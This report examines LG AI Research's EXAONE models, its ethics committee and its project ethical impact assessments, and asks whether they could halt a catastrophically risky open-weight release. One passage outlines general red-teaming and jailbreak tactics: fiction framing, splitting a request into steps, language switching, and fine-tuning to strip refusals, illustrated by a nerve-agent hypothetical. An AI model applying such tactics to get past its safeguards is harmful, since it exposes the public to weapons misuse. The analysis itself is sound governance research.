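# LG AI Research's AI ethics committee and accountability reports, and whether they reach catastrophic risk and model release

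## LG AI Research, its EXAONE models and its five ethics principles

LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of LG Group, a South Korean conglomerate founded in 1947 with companies in electronics, chemicals, telecommunications and energy. The group launched it in December 2020 as a research hub for these companies. Its main product is EXAONE, short for "Expert AI for Everyone", a family of large AI models that write text and code and, in some versions, read images. The laboratory also works on industrial problems, such as predicting how long a battery will last, detecting defective products and finding candidate drugs. It has dealt with about a hundred such problems since 2020, according to 황's article for the Korean news site iNews24, *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준* (2026).

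Bae Kyunghoon led the laboratory when LG announced its ethics principles in 2022 and still led it in December 2024. That month he said he wanted EXAONE to become a frontier model, with "artificial super intelligence that can be applied to real-world industries" as the goal (LG, 2024). Two co-heads, Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim, signed the foreword of LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), the latest of its yearly public reports on how it carries out the principles.

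The EXAONE licence names another LG company, LG Management Development Institute, as the models' owner and licensor. LG's November 2026 appointments point to the same arrangement. In *하범종 LG 사장, LG경영개발원장 내정…그룹 감사·경영진단 총괄* (2026), 박 listed the promotions at LG AI Research under the institute and reported that the institute's next head, Ha Beom-jong, will also run audit for the whole group.

### The EXAONE models and their licences

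The first EXAONE model, from December 2021, had 300 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual rough measure of its size. LG kept that model and its successor private. In August 2024 it began publishing weights, starting with a much smaller model.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | 300 billion | kept private | – |
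| EXAONE 2.0 | July 2023 | no figure in LG's timeline | kept private | – |
| EXAONE 3.0 | August 2024 | 7.8 billion | open | LG's own |
| EXAONE 3.5 | December 2024 | 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion | open | LG's own |
| EXAONE Deep | March 2025 | several sizes, from 2.4 billion | open | LG's own |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 32 billion | open | LG's own |
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | 236 billion (23 billion active) | open | LG's own |
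| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 July 2026 | 750 billion (37 billion active) | open | Apache 2.0 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | 9 November 2026 | further training of 2.0 | access through an API | – |

The "active" figures reflect a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text and so needs less computation than its full size suggests. The "K" models are the ones LG built for the South Korean government's foundation-model project. A side branch, EXAONE 4.5, handles images as well as text. LG released it in April 2026 and lists it at 33 billion parameters on *LG AI EXAONE*, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

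LG presents K-EXAONE 2.5, its newest model, as a test of training methods for a bigger release. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reported the company's claim that performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70 percent since the July model. On one of them, a test of automating office tasks, the score rose from 16.9 to 74.6.

These are LG's own measurements, and 이 was rightly cautious about them in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (2026), an article for the news agency Newspim. K-EXAONE 2.5 beat the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by a point or two on three of four tests of agents (AI systems that plan and use tools by themselves), but Flash is DeepSeek's lighter model, not its best. K-EXAONE 2.5 lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of the four, with a gap of about five points in software engineering.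 So LG is probably a little behind the strongest open models and further behind the closed American ones, but it is closing in quickly. Lim has promised a model with "frontier-level performance" by January 2027, and any judgement about dangerous capabilities would matter most for that model.

The licences changed as the models grew. An earlier one, the non-commercial version of LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, gave LG extensive control, at least on paper. Users could run and modify a model only for research and education. They could not sell anything built on it or use it to improve a competing model, and they agreed not to use it for unlawful or harmful purposes. If LG ended the agreement, users had to stop using the model, destroy every copy and certify the destruction in writing.

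LG released K-EXAONE 2.0, by far its largest open model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Companies may use the model commercially, change it, redistribute it and build their own versions without special conditions from LG, as 서 explained in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (2026). Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses and the permission it grants is irrevocable, so LG dropped its contractual controls by adopting it. LG AI Research said it switched licences to promote openness and wider adoption.

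### Open weights and red teaming

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. A developer can instead keep the parameters on its own computers and let users send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API).

In practice, the difference is who controls the machine the model runs on. Anyone with enough hardware can download K-EXAONE 2.0 from Hugging Face, and LG AI Research's model page, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, gives the commands for doing so. After that, LG does not see the requests and cannot filter the answers or switch the model off. The user can also train the model further, which can weaken the refusals that the developer put in. LG has so far offered K-EXAONE 2.5 through keys that it issues and can withdraw, so users cannot copy the model or train it further, and LG can see the requests, filter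 the answers and switch the model off.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of how well AI models can stand in for Korean survey respondents, used K-EXAONE as its open model. It argues that open weights help reproducibility because a researcher can keep and rerun them indefinitely, while hosted commercial models can drift over time. LG's co-heads make a broader case in the foreword to the 2025 report, warning that the rewards of AI could go to a few early movers and leave everyone else dependent.

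A model's size partly limits misuse because running it takes expensive hardware. A model of 750 billion parameters needs several high-end graphics processors, and Cho Hyun-jik, a team leader in LG's EXAONE Lab, said LG opened an API because users had complained about this. The limit is most effective against casual users. A well-funded group can buy or rent the hardware, and other companies can host an open model and sell access to it. The survey researchers used K-EXAONE through a hosted service.

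A developer can't undo the release of an open model. LG AI Research counted more than 8.8 million downloads of EXAONE models by December 2025, including more than 500,000 within two weeks of the release of EXAONE 4.0's 32-billion-parameter version. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an API model can fix it the same day, but for an open model the useful checks come before release.

One of those checks is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. A red teamer might ask for something harmful outright, then present the request as fiction, split it into steps that look harmless, switch languages, or keep pressing over a long conversation. The testers record what worked, the developer retrains the model or adds filters, and the testers try again. Both staff and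 outsiders can do this, and outsiders are less likely to overlook the same problems as the developer. LG's co-heads say that the laboratory uses both.

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none is left, because the result depends on the testers' skill, how long they had and what they thought to look for. Open-weight models are harder to test because a determined attacker would retrain the model first, and a tester who only types requests hasn't tried that.

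### The five principles

LG announced its principles in August 2022 as a basis for the conduct of all employees who research or use AI, across the whole group. There are five, with two commitments under each. In paraphrase, LG AI Research's *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research* gave them as follows:

- Humanity: LG AI benefits humanity and society. It does not violate human rights.
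- Fairness: LG AI treats everyone fairly and respects diversity. It avoids unfair discrimination based on a person's characteristics.
- Safety: LG AI works safely and robustly. It predicts potential risks and responds to them.
- Accountability: LG AI defines the roles and responsibilities of the people who develop and use it. It strives to work as humans intend.
- Transparency: LG AI is open with customers, so that they can understand and trust it. Its algorithms and data follow principles and standards of transparency.

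Every line has "LG AI" as its subject, and it is not always clear whether that means the company or its software. It could mean the software in a commitment to work robustly, but it must mean the company in a commitment to define responsibilities, which only people can do. The commitments are also of different kinds, though LG does not group them that way.

Four of the ten are duties to predict and respond to risks, assign roles, explain the systems to customers, and manage algorithms and data according to a standard. An outsider could later check whether anyone had carried them out. Two are prohibitions on violating rights and on unfair discrimination. The remaining four are aspirations to be of benefit, to be fair, to be safe and robust, and to work as intended. They describe the results LG hopes for, but not how anyone would achieve them or what happens if they don't.

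The duty most relevant to large-scale harm is the one about potential risks. In English, the 2022 text said that LG AI predicts risks and does not violate human rights, while the 2025 report says that it measures risks and respects human rights. This may be only a new translation, since the Korean text on LG AI Research's website keeps the older sense in both places. Measuring and predicting are still different tasks, because a laboratory can measure what a model does in a test today but has to predict harm from a capability that nobody has yet seen misused.

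The explanatory paragraphs under the principles are a little firmer than the principles themselves. LG commits under safety to verify its systems rigorously and to keep assessing potential hazards. In the Korean version, it also promises under accountability to have verification procedures so that its AI works as intended. The English accountability paragraph in the 2025 report includes only a commitment to define roles.

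None of the ten commitments deals with the release of a model. LG does not define what level of risk would be too much or who would decide, and it does not commit to holding back a system that fails verification. In 2022 the company said it would plan the implementation of the principles so that they did not violate or regulate the autonomy of research. An order to stop training a model, or not to publish it, would regulate that autonomy fairly strongly. The assurance is understandable if researchers feared a new layer of approvals, and LG has since made ethics reviews mandatory for research projects, so it is weak evidence of current practice. It does show that the principles began as guidance for researchers, not a power over them.

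### The two outside texts

LG AI Research prepared its 2025 report in accordance with two outside texts, which the report's first appendix covers. The older is South Korea's National Guidelines for AI Ethics, announced in December 2020. The guidelines' three basic principles are human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Their ten requirements cover human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. They are voluntary and apply to everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI.

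The other is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It is much longer than the Korean guidelines and sets out four broad values and ten principles. The principles include safety and security, human oversight, and proportionality, meaning that the use of AI should not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. The Recommendation then lists policy areas in which states should act. The first is ethical impact assessment, a structured review of a system's possible harms, and LG's own project review has the same name. The Recommendation also calls for broad testing before release where a system may endanger human rights. It does not bind states as a treaty would, and it binds companies even less.

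All five of LG's principles have a counterpart in both texts, so reporting against them is a fair test of whether LG covers the usual topics in AI ethics, but not of much else. Governments agreed on both texts before ChatGPT existed, mainly with discrimination, surveillance, privacy and opaque decisions in mind. Neither text sets a level of capability at which a developer should stop, and a company could satisfy all five principles without asking whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

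Since 2022, LG has built on its principles with measures including an ethics committee of internal executives, project reviews, a safety benchmark and yearly reports. The question is whether these measures let LG judge catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, and whether anyone at LG could use that judgement to stop the release of an EXAONE model before its weights are public.

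## The ethics committee and the bodies around it

The AI Ethics Committee is the body at LG AI Research most likely to have the job of stopping a model on ethical grounds, if anyone does. Staff, specialists and volunteers work below the committee, and two other bodies connect the laboratory with the other LG companies. The governance chapter of the 2025 report has a chart of all of them and briefly describes what most of them do.

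### The bodies in the 2025 report

In its English chart, LG AI Research describes the committee's members as "Internal Executives" and its job as reviewing ethical issues and making the final decision on them. In the text beside the chart, it describes the committee as the highest decision-making body, which sets the strategic direction. A committee can set direction by approving a plan once a year, but to decide ethical issues it has to review particular projects while they can still be changed. LG doesn't explain how much of each the committee does.

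The Korean edition of the same report, LG AI Research's *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), has a different chart, in which the committee consists of internal executives and 외부 자문, or outside advisers. The Korean word suggests consultation more than membership, so the executives presumably decide and the outsiders advise them. But LG doesn't explain the arrangement, and someone who reads only the English edition would not know that there were any outsiders. The Korean chart also limits the committee to issues within the institute, which the English one does not.

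The AI Ethics Office is the committee's staff. Its specialists plan and run risk management (including the ethical impact assessment of each project), follow AI policy around the world, handle partnerships, train employees and organise the group-level bodies. In *Why AI Ethicists Constantly Challenge*, an interview on the company's website, LG AI Research ethicist Soyoung An described the work as asking what problems a technology will cause and finding answers in advance. Myoungshin Kim, another ethicist, came from AI policy. She relies on An to explain the technology and said she sometimes doesn't understand developers' answers.

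The two also touched on more extreme dangers. Kim said a friend had thought her job was to prevent the Terminator, which she called not exactly accurate. An said that preparing for the high-risk AI of the future was important, but that the laboratory was also working on present problems, mainly citing social bias in generated images. She then said that keeping AI technology closed widens the gap between companies, while publishing all of it could make malicious use easier for ordinary people, a trade-off that applies directly to EXAONE. The interview took place in 2024, the year LG began to publish model weights, so the ethics staff knew the argument against open release at about that time.

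LG AI Research launched the AI Safety Task Force in 2025 to do the technical work. Its members specialise in ethics, policy, model research, service planning and guardrails, which are filters and checks around a model. Ethics staff set standards, researchers turn them into software, and service managers report risks they notice from the user's side. The task force maintains LG's list of 226 AI risks and works on the safety of the EXAONE models and of ChatEXAONE, LG's chat service. Its guardrails use retrieval, meaning the system looks up relevant documents as it prepares an answer. They can protect ChatEXAONE, but not a model that people have downloaded.

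The Advocacy Network is made up of employee volunteers who help plan the laboratory's ethics seminars and suggest improvements to its ethics policies. LG AI Research's *Red Team Research Trends and Applications for Generative AI* lists the seminars' attendees as researchers, business developers, lawyers, designers, data scientists and education planners.

At group level, the AI Council consists of the LG companies' chief technology officers or CDOs (usually short for chief digital or chief data officer). The chart doesn't show what the council does. The ethics officers of the main LG companies meet every quarter in the AI Ethics Working Group to compare problems, practices and new regulations. LG describes the working group's role as consultation, so it probably can't give orders to a member company.

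The committee seems to have no authority outside the laboratory. LG Electronics has its own AI Committee of executives, and LG U+, the group's telecommunications company, had an AI Ethics Committee "Scheduled to Operate" when the 2025 report came out. A slide from Kim (2024), in *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education*, does list the committee, along with recruiting and education, among the things LG AI Research spreads to its affiliates. Given the limit in the Korean chart, this probably means that other companies copy the model rather than bring their cases to the committee.

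### How the structure changed

When LG (2022) published its ethics principles, it set up a task force within LG AI Research to teach the principles and check for ethical problems during research and development. It also planned the Working Group, with ten LG companies, for the end of that year. The original announcement did not include the committee, which existed by February 2024, when Asia Business Daily's *LG Participates in UNESCO AI Ethics Forum... "Only Korean Company"* listed it with four other bodies.

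| Job | August 2022 | February 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | – | AI Ethics Committee | AI Ethics Committee |
| Reviews and training | ethics check task force | secretariat | AI Ethics Office |
| Finding and fixing flaws in models | – | Red Team | AI Safety Task Force |
| Taking part as an employee | – | Research and Activity Group | Advocacy Network |
| Contact between LG companies | Working Group (planned) | Working Group | Working Group, AI Council |

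The rows match bodies with similar jobs or names, and LG has not published an account of which body replaced which. The match is firmest for the AI Ethics Office. The Korean edition of the 2025 report still calls it 사무국, the usual word for a secretariat, so its name may have changed only in English.

The biggest change, in the third row, is that the 2025 chart has no body like the Red Team, which Asia Business Daily described as looking for errors in algorithms and models and for weaknesses in systems. LG still does red teaming, but the task force's stated job is to make the models and services safer. Builders who work next to testers can fix flaws quickly, but a separate red team can report a model's flaws without also being responsible for getting them fixed in time. LG has not said whether its internal testers still have that separation.

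LG AI Research also widened its review of projects. In the 2023 process, experts met to examine selected key tasks, according to *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*. From 2024 the laboratory assessed every project, according to its *AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2*. A committee of busy executives can't examine them all in depth, so it is important to know who picks the issues it sees.

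### One issue, from a researcher's desk to the committee

Suppose a researcher on the next open EXAONE model finds that a little extra training makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent, which it normally refuses to do. From LG's published material, the issue would travel roughly like this:

1. The researcher's team reports it in the project's ethical impact assessment. This step is documented. The assessment is mandatory for all research projects, as Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reported, and one of the questions on Kim's slides is whether users could use the system to harm people.
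2. The team agrees on a fix and gives it a priority, a person in charge and a deadline. This is documented too.
3. The AI Ethics Office reads the entry and challenges it if the fix looks weak. This is partly inferred. The Office runs the assessment, and An described asking such questions as her job, but LG has not published a rule that the Office must approve an entry.
4. The AI Safety Task Force works on the model. The task force's job is documented, but the handover from the project team is inferred.
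5. Someone, probably in the Office, puts the issue before the committee. This is inferred.
6. The committee makes a final decision. Its remit to do so is documented, but the governance chapter contains no example of a decision.
7. The decision goes back to the project team, which carries it out. This is inferred, although the assessment does end with a check on whether the team carried out the agreed fixes.

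The procedure is clear for individual projects but vague above the Office. The fifth step is weak. LG ranks fixes on a four-level scale from highest priority to optional. The top level would be an obvious trigger for sending a matter to the committee, but LG uses the scale only to set the order of work. Some fixes are unfinished when a project ends. LG carries these over to later projects and does not mention telling the committee about them.

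Without a written trigger, whether a project is reviewed depends on the judgement of whoever stands between it and the committee. That may well be the head of strategy. Youchul Kim has held the post since 2021, according to a speaker biography from UN Global Compact, the United Nations' initiative on responsible business. He led the release of the ethics principles and set up and ran the risk management process. He was also responsible for the research portfolio and for strategic partnerships. This combination could help, since he would know early which projects carry the most risk. But the person best placed to send a model up for review may also have planned the project and promised the result to a partner.

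### The committee against the design choices for an ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and LG's committee fits that definition. They focus mainly on harm to large groups of people, including unlikely but very severe harm. They divide the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They don't recommend a single design, so their list is more useful as a set of questions than as a scorecard.

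Ethics boards could advise the board of directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles and receive reports from whistleblowers. LG's phrase about reviewing ethical issues could cover most of these responsibilities but specifies none of them. It still leaves the committee at least one way to reach a decision about a release. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board at Google could interpret the principle "be socially beneficial" as ruling out the release of a model that is easy to misuse, and LG's committee could interpret its own safety principle in the same way. LG has not said whether the committee has ever done so, or whether a model release counts as an ethical issue.

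The whistleblower role matters in the nerve-agent case if the researcher's own manager wants to release the model. LG's chart shows no way for an employee to go straight to the committee. The Advocacy Network comes closest, but its members suggest policy changes and don't bring cases.

LG discloses that the committee is internal, which is the main point about its legal structure. Schuett and colleagues think that internal boards get information more easily and understand the company better. But senior management can disband them, and making their decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a board should have a direct line to the company's directors. LG has not disclosed whether its committee reports to the directors of LG Management Development Institute, the company that owns the models.

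Internal audit could be another check, because it normally has some independence from the people whose work it examines. That independence is doubtful here, since the institute's next head is also due to run audit for the whole group.

LG discloses least about the committee's members. They are executives, perhaps with outside advisers, but neither edition's governance chapter gives their names, their number, how LG appoints them or how long they serve. LG AI Research's summaries of the 2023 and 2024 reports and the press coverage in Asia Business Daily omit these details too. The co-heads, Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim, are obvious candidates for seats, but LG has not confirmed that they are members. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues could find the size of every board in their table, from 8 members at Google to 22 at Meta. Names would be more useful than a number because they would show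 whether anyone on the committee knows about weapons, cyberattacks or the law, as well as language models.

Digital Today's *LG unveils Korean version of universal AI risk taxonomy* mentions an LG group of outside scholars with a similar-sounding title, an international advisory committee of 15 academics from institutions including Harvard and New York University. That committee belongs to the AI ethics course that LG AI Research is developing with UNESCO, and nothing in the article connects it with decisions about EXAONE.

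Decision rules often determine what a board can do. If a board needs a large majority or a high quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid vote), it will tend not to act. If only the company can call a meeting, the board may not meet in an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, has published bylaws on these points, and its members decide by a majority of those present. LG has disclosed that its committee's decisions are final and that the Working Group meets quarterly. It has not published how often the committee meets, who can call a meeting, whether members vote or what happens when they disagree. It also has not described any case, even with the details removed. LG already publishes yearly counts of the risks identified in its projects, so it could add the number that reached the committee with very little extra work.

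The committee does better on resources, at least on paper. It has a permanent staff in the Office, technical specialists in the task force and outside red teamers under contract to the laboratory. Many boards have had less. The ethics board at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, had two official meetings a year and relied on another organisation for staff support. LG doesn't say whether its committee can use these resources itself. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from a board or present it in a flattering way, even without meaning to. A committee that reads only the summaries it is given could miss the nerve-agent problem. It would be much better placed if it could ask the outside red team directly for its results or order another test.

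### Executives or outsiders

The main argument for a committee of executives is that they have powers an outside ethicist lacks. The people who run LG AI Research can delay a training run, move researchers to a safety problem and tell a partner that a model will be late. They also know which products use a model and what a delay would cost, so they can find a less costly remedy than refusing release, such as offering the model through an API first. Schuett and colleagues point to an internal committee at Google DeepMind that, by the company's account, had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes.

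External boards have a poor record. Google shut down its outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some members. Axon announced a plan for drones with Tasers in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon effectively ended the board. Even if a contract makes an outside board's decisions binding, the company can break the contract, release the model and pay the penalty. As of 2023, the only board with binding decisions that Schuett and colleagues knew of was Meta's, which rules on posts, not models.

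Still, the Axon case also shows a benefit of having outsiders, since the public learned from their resignation that something had gone wrong. An LG executive who lost an argument in the committee would be unlikely to resign publicly, and LG has not published any other way for the public to learn about the disagreement.

The more serious argument for outside members is the conflict of interest. If Lim sits on the committee, he would be judging whether to miss his own January 2027 deadline for a frontier-level model, and colleagues who wanted a delay would have to oppose him. How much this matters depends on who would suffer from a mistake. LG's executives have good reason to avoid training on data LG has no right to use, or letting ChatEXAONE insult customers, because LG would be sued or lose those customers. But if someone uses a downloaded model to help make a weapon, the victims are strangers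 and the link to LG may be impossible to prove, while the benefits of publishing the model come immediately.

LG sells televisions, batteries and phone contracts under one name, so a disaster that investigators traced to EXAONE would hurt it far more than it would hurt a start-up. That gives its executives some reason for caution, but a weak one when the disaster is unlikely and the deadline is three months away.

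Executives are a reasonable choice to judge the ordinary issues that make up most of the laboratory's ethics work, but a poor choice to be the only judges of catastrophic risk. It would make sense to keep them, since someone has to carry out the decisions, and to add a few outsiders with the right to see test results before a release and to publish their disagreement. The outside advisers in the Korean chart may already partly fill this role. If so, LG could show it by publishing their names and what they see before a model is released.

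## The ethical impact assessment of each project

The mandatory ethical impact assessment runs from a project's planning to its end. If anyone at the laboratory recorded a catastrophic risk before a release, they would most likely do so in this assessment. It therefore matters which risks teams record in practice and how recording a risk can affect a project.

### The three steps before 2024

LG's first procedure, the AI Risk Management Process, had three steps. Experts from several fields first looked for possible ethical problems in a research task. They then rated each problem by its risk and by how hard it would be to solve, and used the two ratings to decide what to tackle first. The last step was to check whether the team had dealt with the problems and to keep a written record. LG AI Research put selected tasks through the process and highlighted one of them, a project to make customer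 consultations more efficient.

LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*, a summary of the 2024 report, describes 2022 and 2023 as a pilot period for the present assessment. Apart from the wider coverage, the main change seems to be that experts used to lead the work, and now the project team answers the questions, describes the risks and proposes the fixes. LG AI Research stresses this in the Korean edition of the 2025 report, where it presents the assessment as a voluntary practice in which staff are the first to think about the effects of their own work.

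The change was probably necessary if LG wanted to assess every project. With 60 or 70 projects a year, a panel of experts would have to review more than one a week. The drawback is that the people who judge a project also want it to succeed, and they may not see a danger outside their own field. For example, a researcher who trains language models may not know which chemistry answers would help a poisoner.

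### The five stages in one project

In a hypothetical case, a city asks LG for a model that monitors street cameras and alerts a control room when someone collapses on the pavement. The project runs from March to October.

**Stage 1, characteristic analysis.** The team fills in a survey about the project, which gives a first estimate of its overall risk. Kim showed six sample questions in 2024:

- Could the project have uses in high-risk areas?
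- Could it harm users or other people physically, mentally, financially or in their rights?
- Do the people it affects include vulnerable groups, such as children or people with disabilities?
- Does the dataset contain legally sensitive information, such as health data?
- Does the dataset represent different groups and regions over a long enough period?
- Could users harm people with the system, deliberately or by accident?

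The street-camera team would have to answer yes to nearly all of the questions, and no to the one about representative data.

In the second stage, **risk identification**, the team turns these answers into concrete scenarios under four headings. "Data" covers unrepresentative datasets, careless preparation and copyright. "Model" covers the licences of open-source components and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. "System" covers unclear responsibilities, weak robustness and misuse by users. "Stakeholders" covers failure to define the end users clearly and harm to other people.

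**Stage 3, mitigation.** The team agrees on a fix for each risk.

In stage 4 (priority and assignment), each fix gets a person in charge, a deadline and a priority of P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (mid-to-long term) or P3 (optional).

**Stage 5 is verification.** At the end of the project, the fix is recorded as "implemented" or "not implemented", and the team documents the whole process.

By October, the record for the street-camera project might look like this:

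| Heading | Risk | Agreed fix | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Most footage comes from summer days in the centre, so the model may miss people at night or in winter coats | Collect night and winter footage from every district | P1 | Not implemented |
| Model | The licence of an open-source component may forbid commercial use | Replace the component | P1 | Implemented |
| System | LG and the city have not agreed who answers for a missed alarm | Write the duties into the contract | P0 | Implemented |
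| System | Operators could use the cameras to follow a particular person | Leave out any search by appearance and log every viewing | P0 | Implemented |
| Stakeholders | The team has counted only the operators as users and forgotten the residents | Meet residents and revise the list | P2 | Implemented |

The assessment has done some good here. The last row resembles a real case. A vision researcher at LG said that having to define the end users reminded the team that citizens were ultimately the users. The team has also found a licence problem in time to fix it.

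But the unresolved item is the one most likely to get someone hurt. The team couldn't collect winter footage before winter, so it leaves the fix to a follow-up project. It can still deliver the model in October without breaking the published procedure, and the city then gets a model that is weakest in its first months of use.

LG AI Research sets priorities by how significant an issue is and how complex it is to resolve, but hasn't published how it combines the two. A problem that is both grave and hard to solve could therefore be rated P0 because it is grave or P2 because the solution will take a long time. A dangerous capability in a language model would often be such a problem, because removing it may mean retraining the model on different data. A P2 rating would allow the model to be released before the fix is finished.

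The verdict in stage 5 is about whether the team carried out a fix, not whether it works. In the example, LG leaves out the search function, but a patient operator could still follow someone from camera to camera. Checking whether a fix works would require testing the finished system, and the published description of stage 5 doesn't include a test.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

LG has published totals for two years.

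| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects assessed | more than 70 | about 60 |
| Potential risks identified | 229 | 219 |
| Share of risks about data | 46% | 60% |
| Fixes implemented | 80.97% | 82.19% |

Teams found three or four risks per project in both years. The 2025 rate corresponds to closing 180 of the 219 risks. No whole number out of 229 gives the 2024 rate of 80.97 percent, so LG may have left out a few risks or counted the fixes separately. The two rates are practically the same. At its 2024 rate, LG would have closed about 177 risks in 2025 instead of 180.

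Asia Business Daily's report on the 2024 figures said that LG AI Research had identified and addressed 229 risks, but the laboratory itself wrote that it had unfortunately not resolved all of them and was still working on some. LG deserves credit for admitting this and for publishing a completion rate.

For 2025, LG also broke the results down by heading. It published only percentages, but just one set of whole numbers fits them all:

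| Heading | Share of risks | Risks | Implemented | Still open | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | 131 | 112 | 19 | 85.5% |
| System | 18% | 40 | 31 | 9 | 77.5% |
| Model | 13% | 28 | 23 | 5 | 82.14% |
| Stakeholders | 9% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| All | 100% | 219 | 180 | 39 | 82.19% |

The most common data risks were unrepresentative data (19 percent of all risks), followed by copyright and poor data preparation (13 percent each). LG AI Research also reviews copyright separately, using an AI agent that traces where datasets come from. Some fixes were technical, such as adding database queries written in many different styles to the training data, or having several people label the same item and comparing the results. Others were organisational, such as regular progress meetings where the division of responsibilities was unclear, and the completion rate counts these the same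 as changes to a model. Unclear division of responsibilities rose from 8 percent of risks in 2024 to 14 percent in 2025, which LG AI Research attributes to its growing number of outside partnerships.

Misuse is the risk on this list that matters most for catastrophic harm, but teams rarely recorded it. LG puts misuse under "system", where about 30 of the 40 entries are for unclear responsibilities. The other ten or so cover misuse, weak robustness and everything else under that heading, so misuse came up at most about ten times in about 60 projects. That same year, LG published EXAONE Deep and EXAONE 4.0 for anyone to download.

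Many of the laboratory's projects are industrial, which could explain part of this, since a model that predicts battery life is hard to misuse. The teams behind the open models may also have recorded misuse as a risk and taken it seriously. LG doesn't list the projects or say which risks came from which, so this can't be ruled out. But the numbers are consistent with a procedure that is good at finding problems with data and contracts, and they provide no evidence that it regularly finds dangerous capabilities.

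The risks that teams find also vary with the kind of project. *글로벌 AI 규범의 변화와 대응* (김, 2024), a set of slides on LG's practice, splits the 2024 results by type of research. Data made up 36 percent of the risks in basic research, 43 percent in applied research and 69 percent in development projects. Stakeholder risks made up 28 percent in basic research and 14 percent in applied research, and the chart shows none for development projects.

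That makes some sense, because a basic research team often can't say who its users will be, while a development team has a customer. But the people a finished product might harm are stakeholders too, and development projects are closest to them. It would be surprising if no development project carried a risk to anyone outside the contract. Perhaps the teams put such risks under another heading, or stopped looking for other people the product could affect once they had a customer.

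### The 39 open risks

To judge the 82 percent, readers need to know which risks are in the other 18 percent. LG already has this information because it assigns every fix a priority from P0 to P3. But both the English and Korean editions of the 2025 report give completion only by heading and by year, and LG's summaries of the 2023 and 2024 reports don't break it down by priority either. IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE, works with LG on ethics certification, and its article *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* repeats the company's totals without a breakdown by priority.

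The published numbers don't show how serious the 39 open risks are. They could all be P3, in which case LG fixed everything important and left some optional improvements for later, or they could include every P0 risk of the year. The truth is probably in between and nearer the harmless end, since people usually do the urgent things first. But this isn't safe to assume, because grave problems often take longer to fix. If the yearly report gave the number of P0 risks found and closed, readers could tell whether any were still open.

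The breakdown by heading is slightly discouraging, because completion was lowest for stakeholders and system, which include harm to other people and misuse. Nine system risks stayed open. About ten system risks concerned misuse and robustness rather than responsibilities, and the open risks could include almost all of these or none of them.

LG AI Research gives three main reasons for unfinished fixes: the project was postponed, the work moved to a later phase, or the team planned to do it in a follow-up project. These are ordinary reasons, and postponement may even mean that a risky product hasn't reached anyone yet. In the English edition, LG says it has linked the open items to future projects to ensure that the fixes continue. In the Korean edition, it says only that it links them so that follow-up projects can discuss making the fixes. IEEE SA repeated the stronger English version.

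The 2025 report has no figures that show which version is more accurate. The 2024 rate implies that teams left more than 40 items open that year. LG hasn't reported how many of those it closed in 2025, or whether the 219 new risks include any of them.

### Completing an assessment and passing one

LG AI Research enforces the assessment through its project management software, and a project can't move to its next stage until the team has completed the evaluation. This rule appears in one sentence of the 2025 report, in a passage about the online ethics course that LG is developing with UNESCO.

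Many companies' ethics reviews have no control like this. A team can't forget the assessment or put it off until the model is finished, when people are less willing to hear about problems.

But the rule LG describes is about completing the assessment, which a team can do whatever its answers are. If the street-camera team records that its model misses half of all collapses at night, rates the problem P0, names an engineer and sets a date, it has done what the assessment requires. LG hasn't published a standard that a team must meet to pass and that someone could find it had failed, or a result that would stop a project.

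The results suggest that unfinished fixes don't stop a project, at least for ordinary risks. LG verifies the fixes at the end of each project and found 39 undone in 2025. Some of these may belong to projects that LG postponed, but the other reasons it gives imply that work continued with the item still open. The AI Ethics Office may well send back weak assessments informally, and a manager who reads an alarming entry can always intervene, but LG doesn't describe either as part of the gate.

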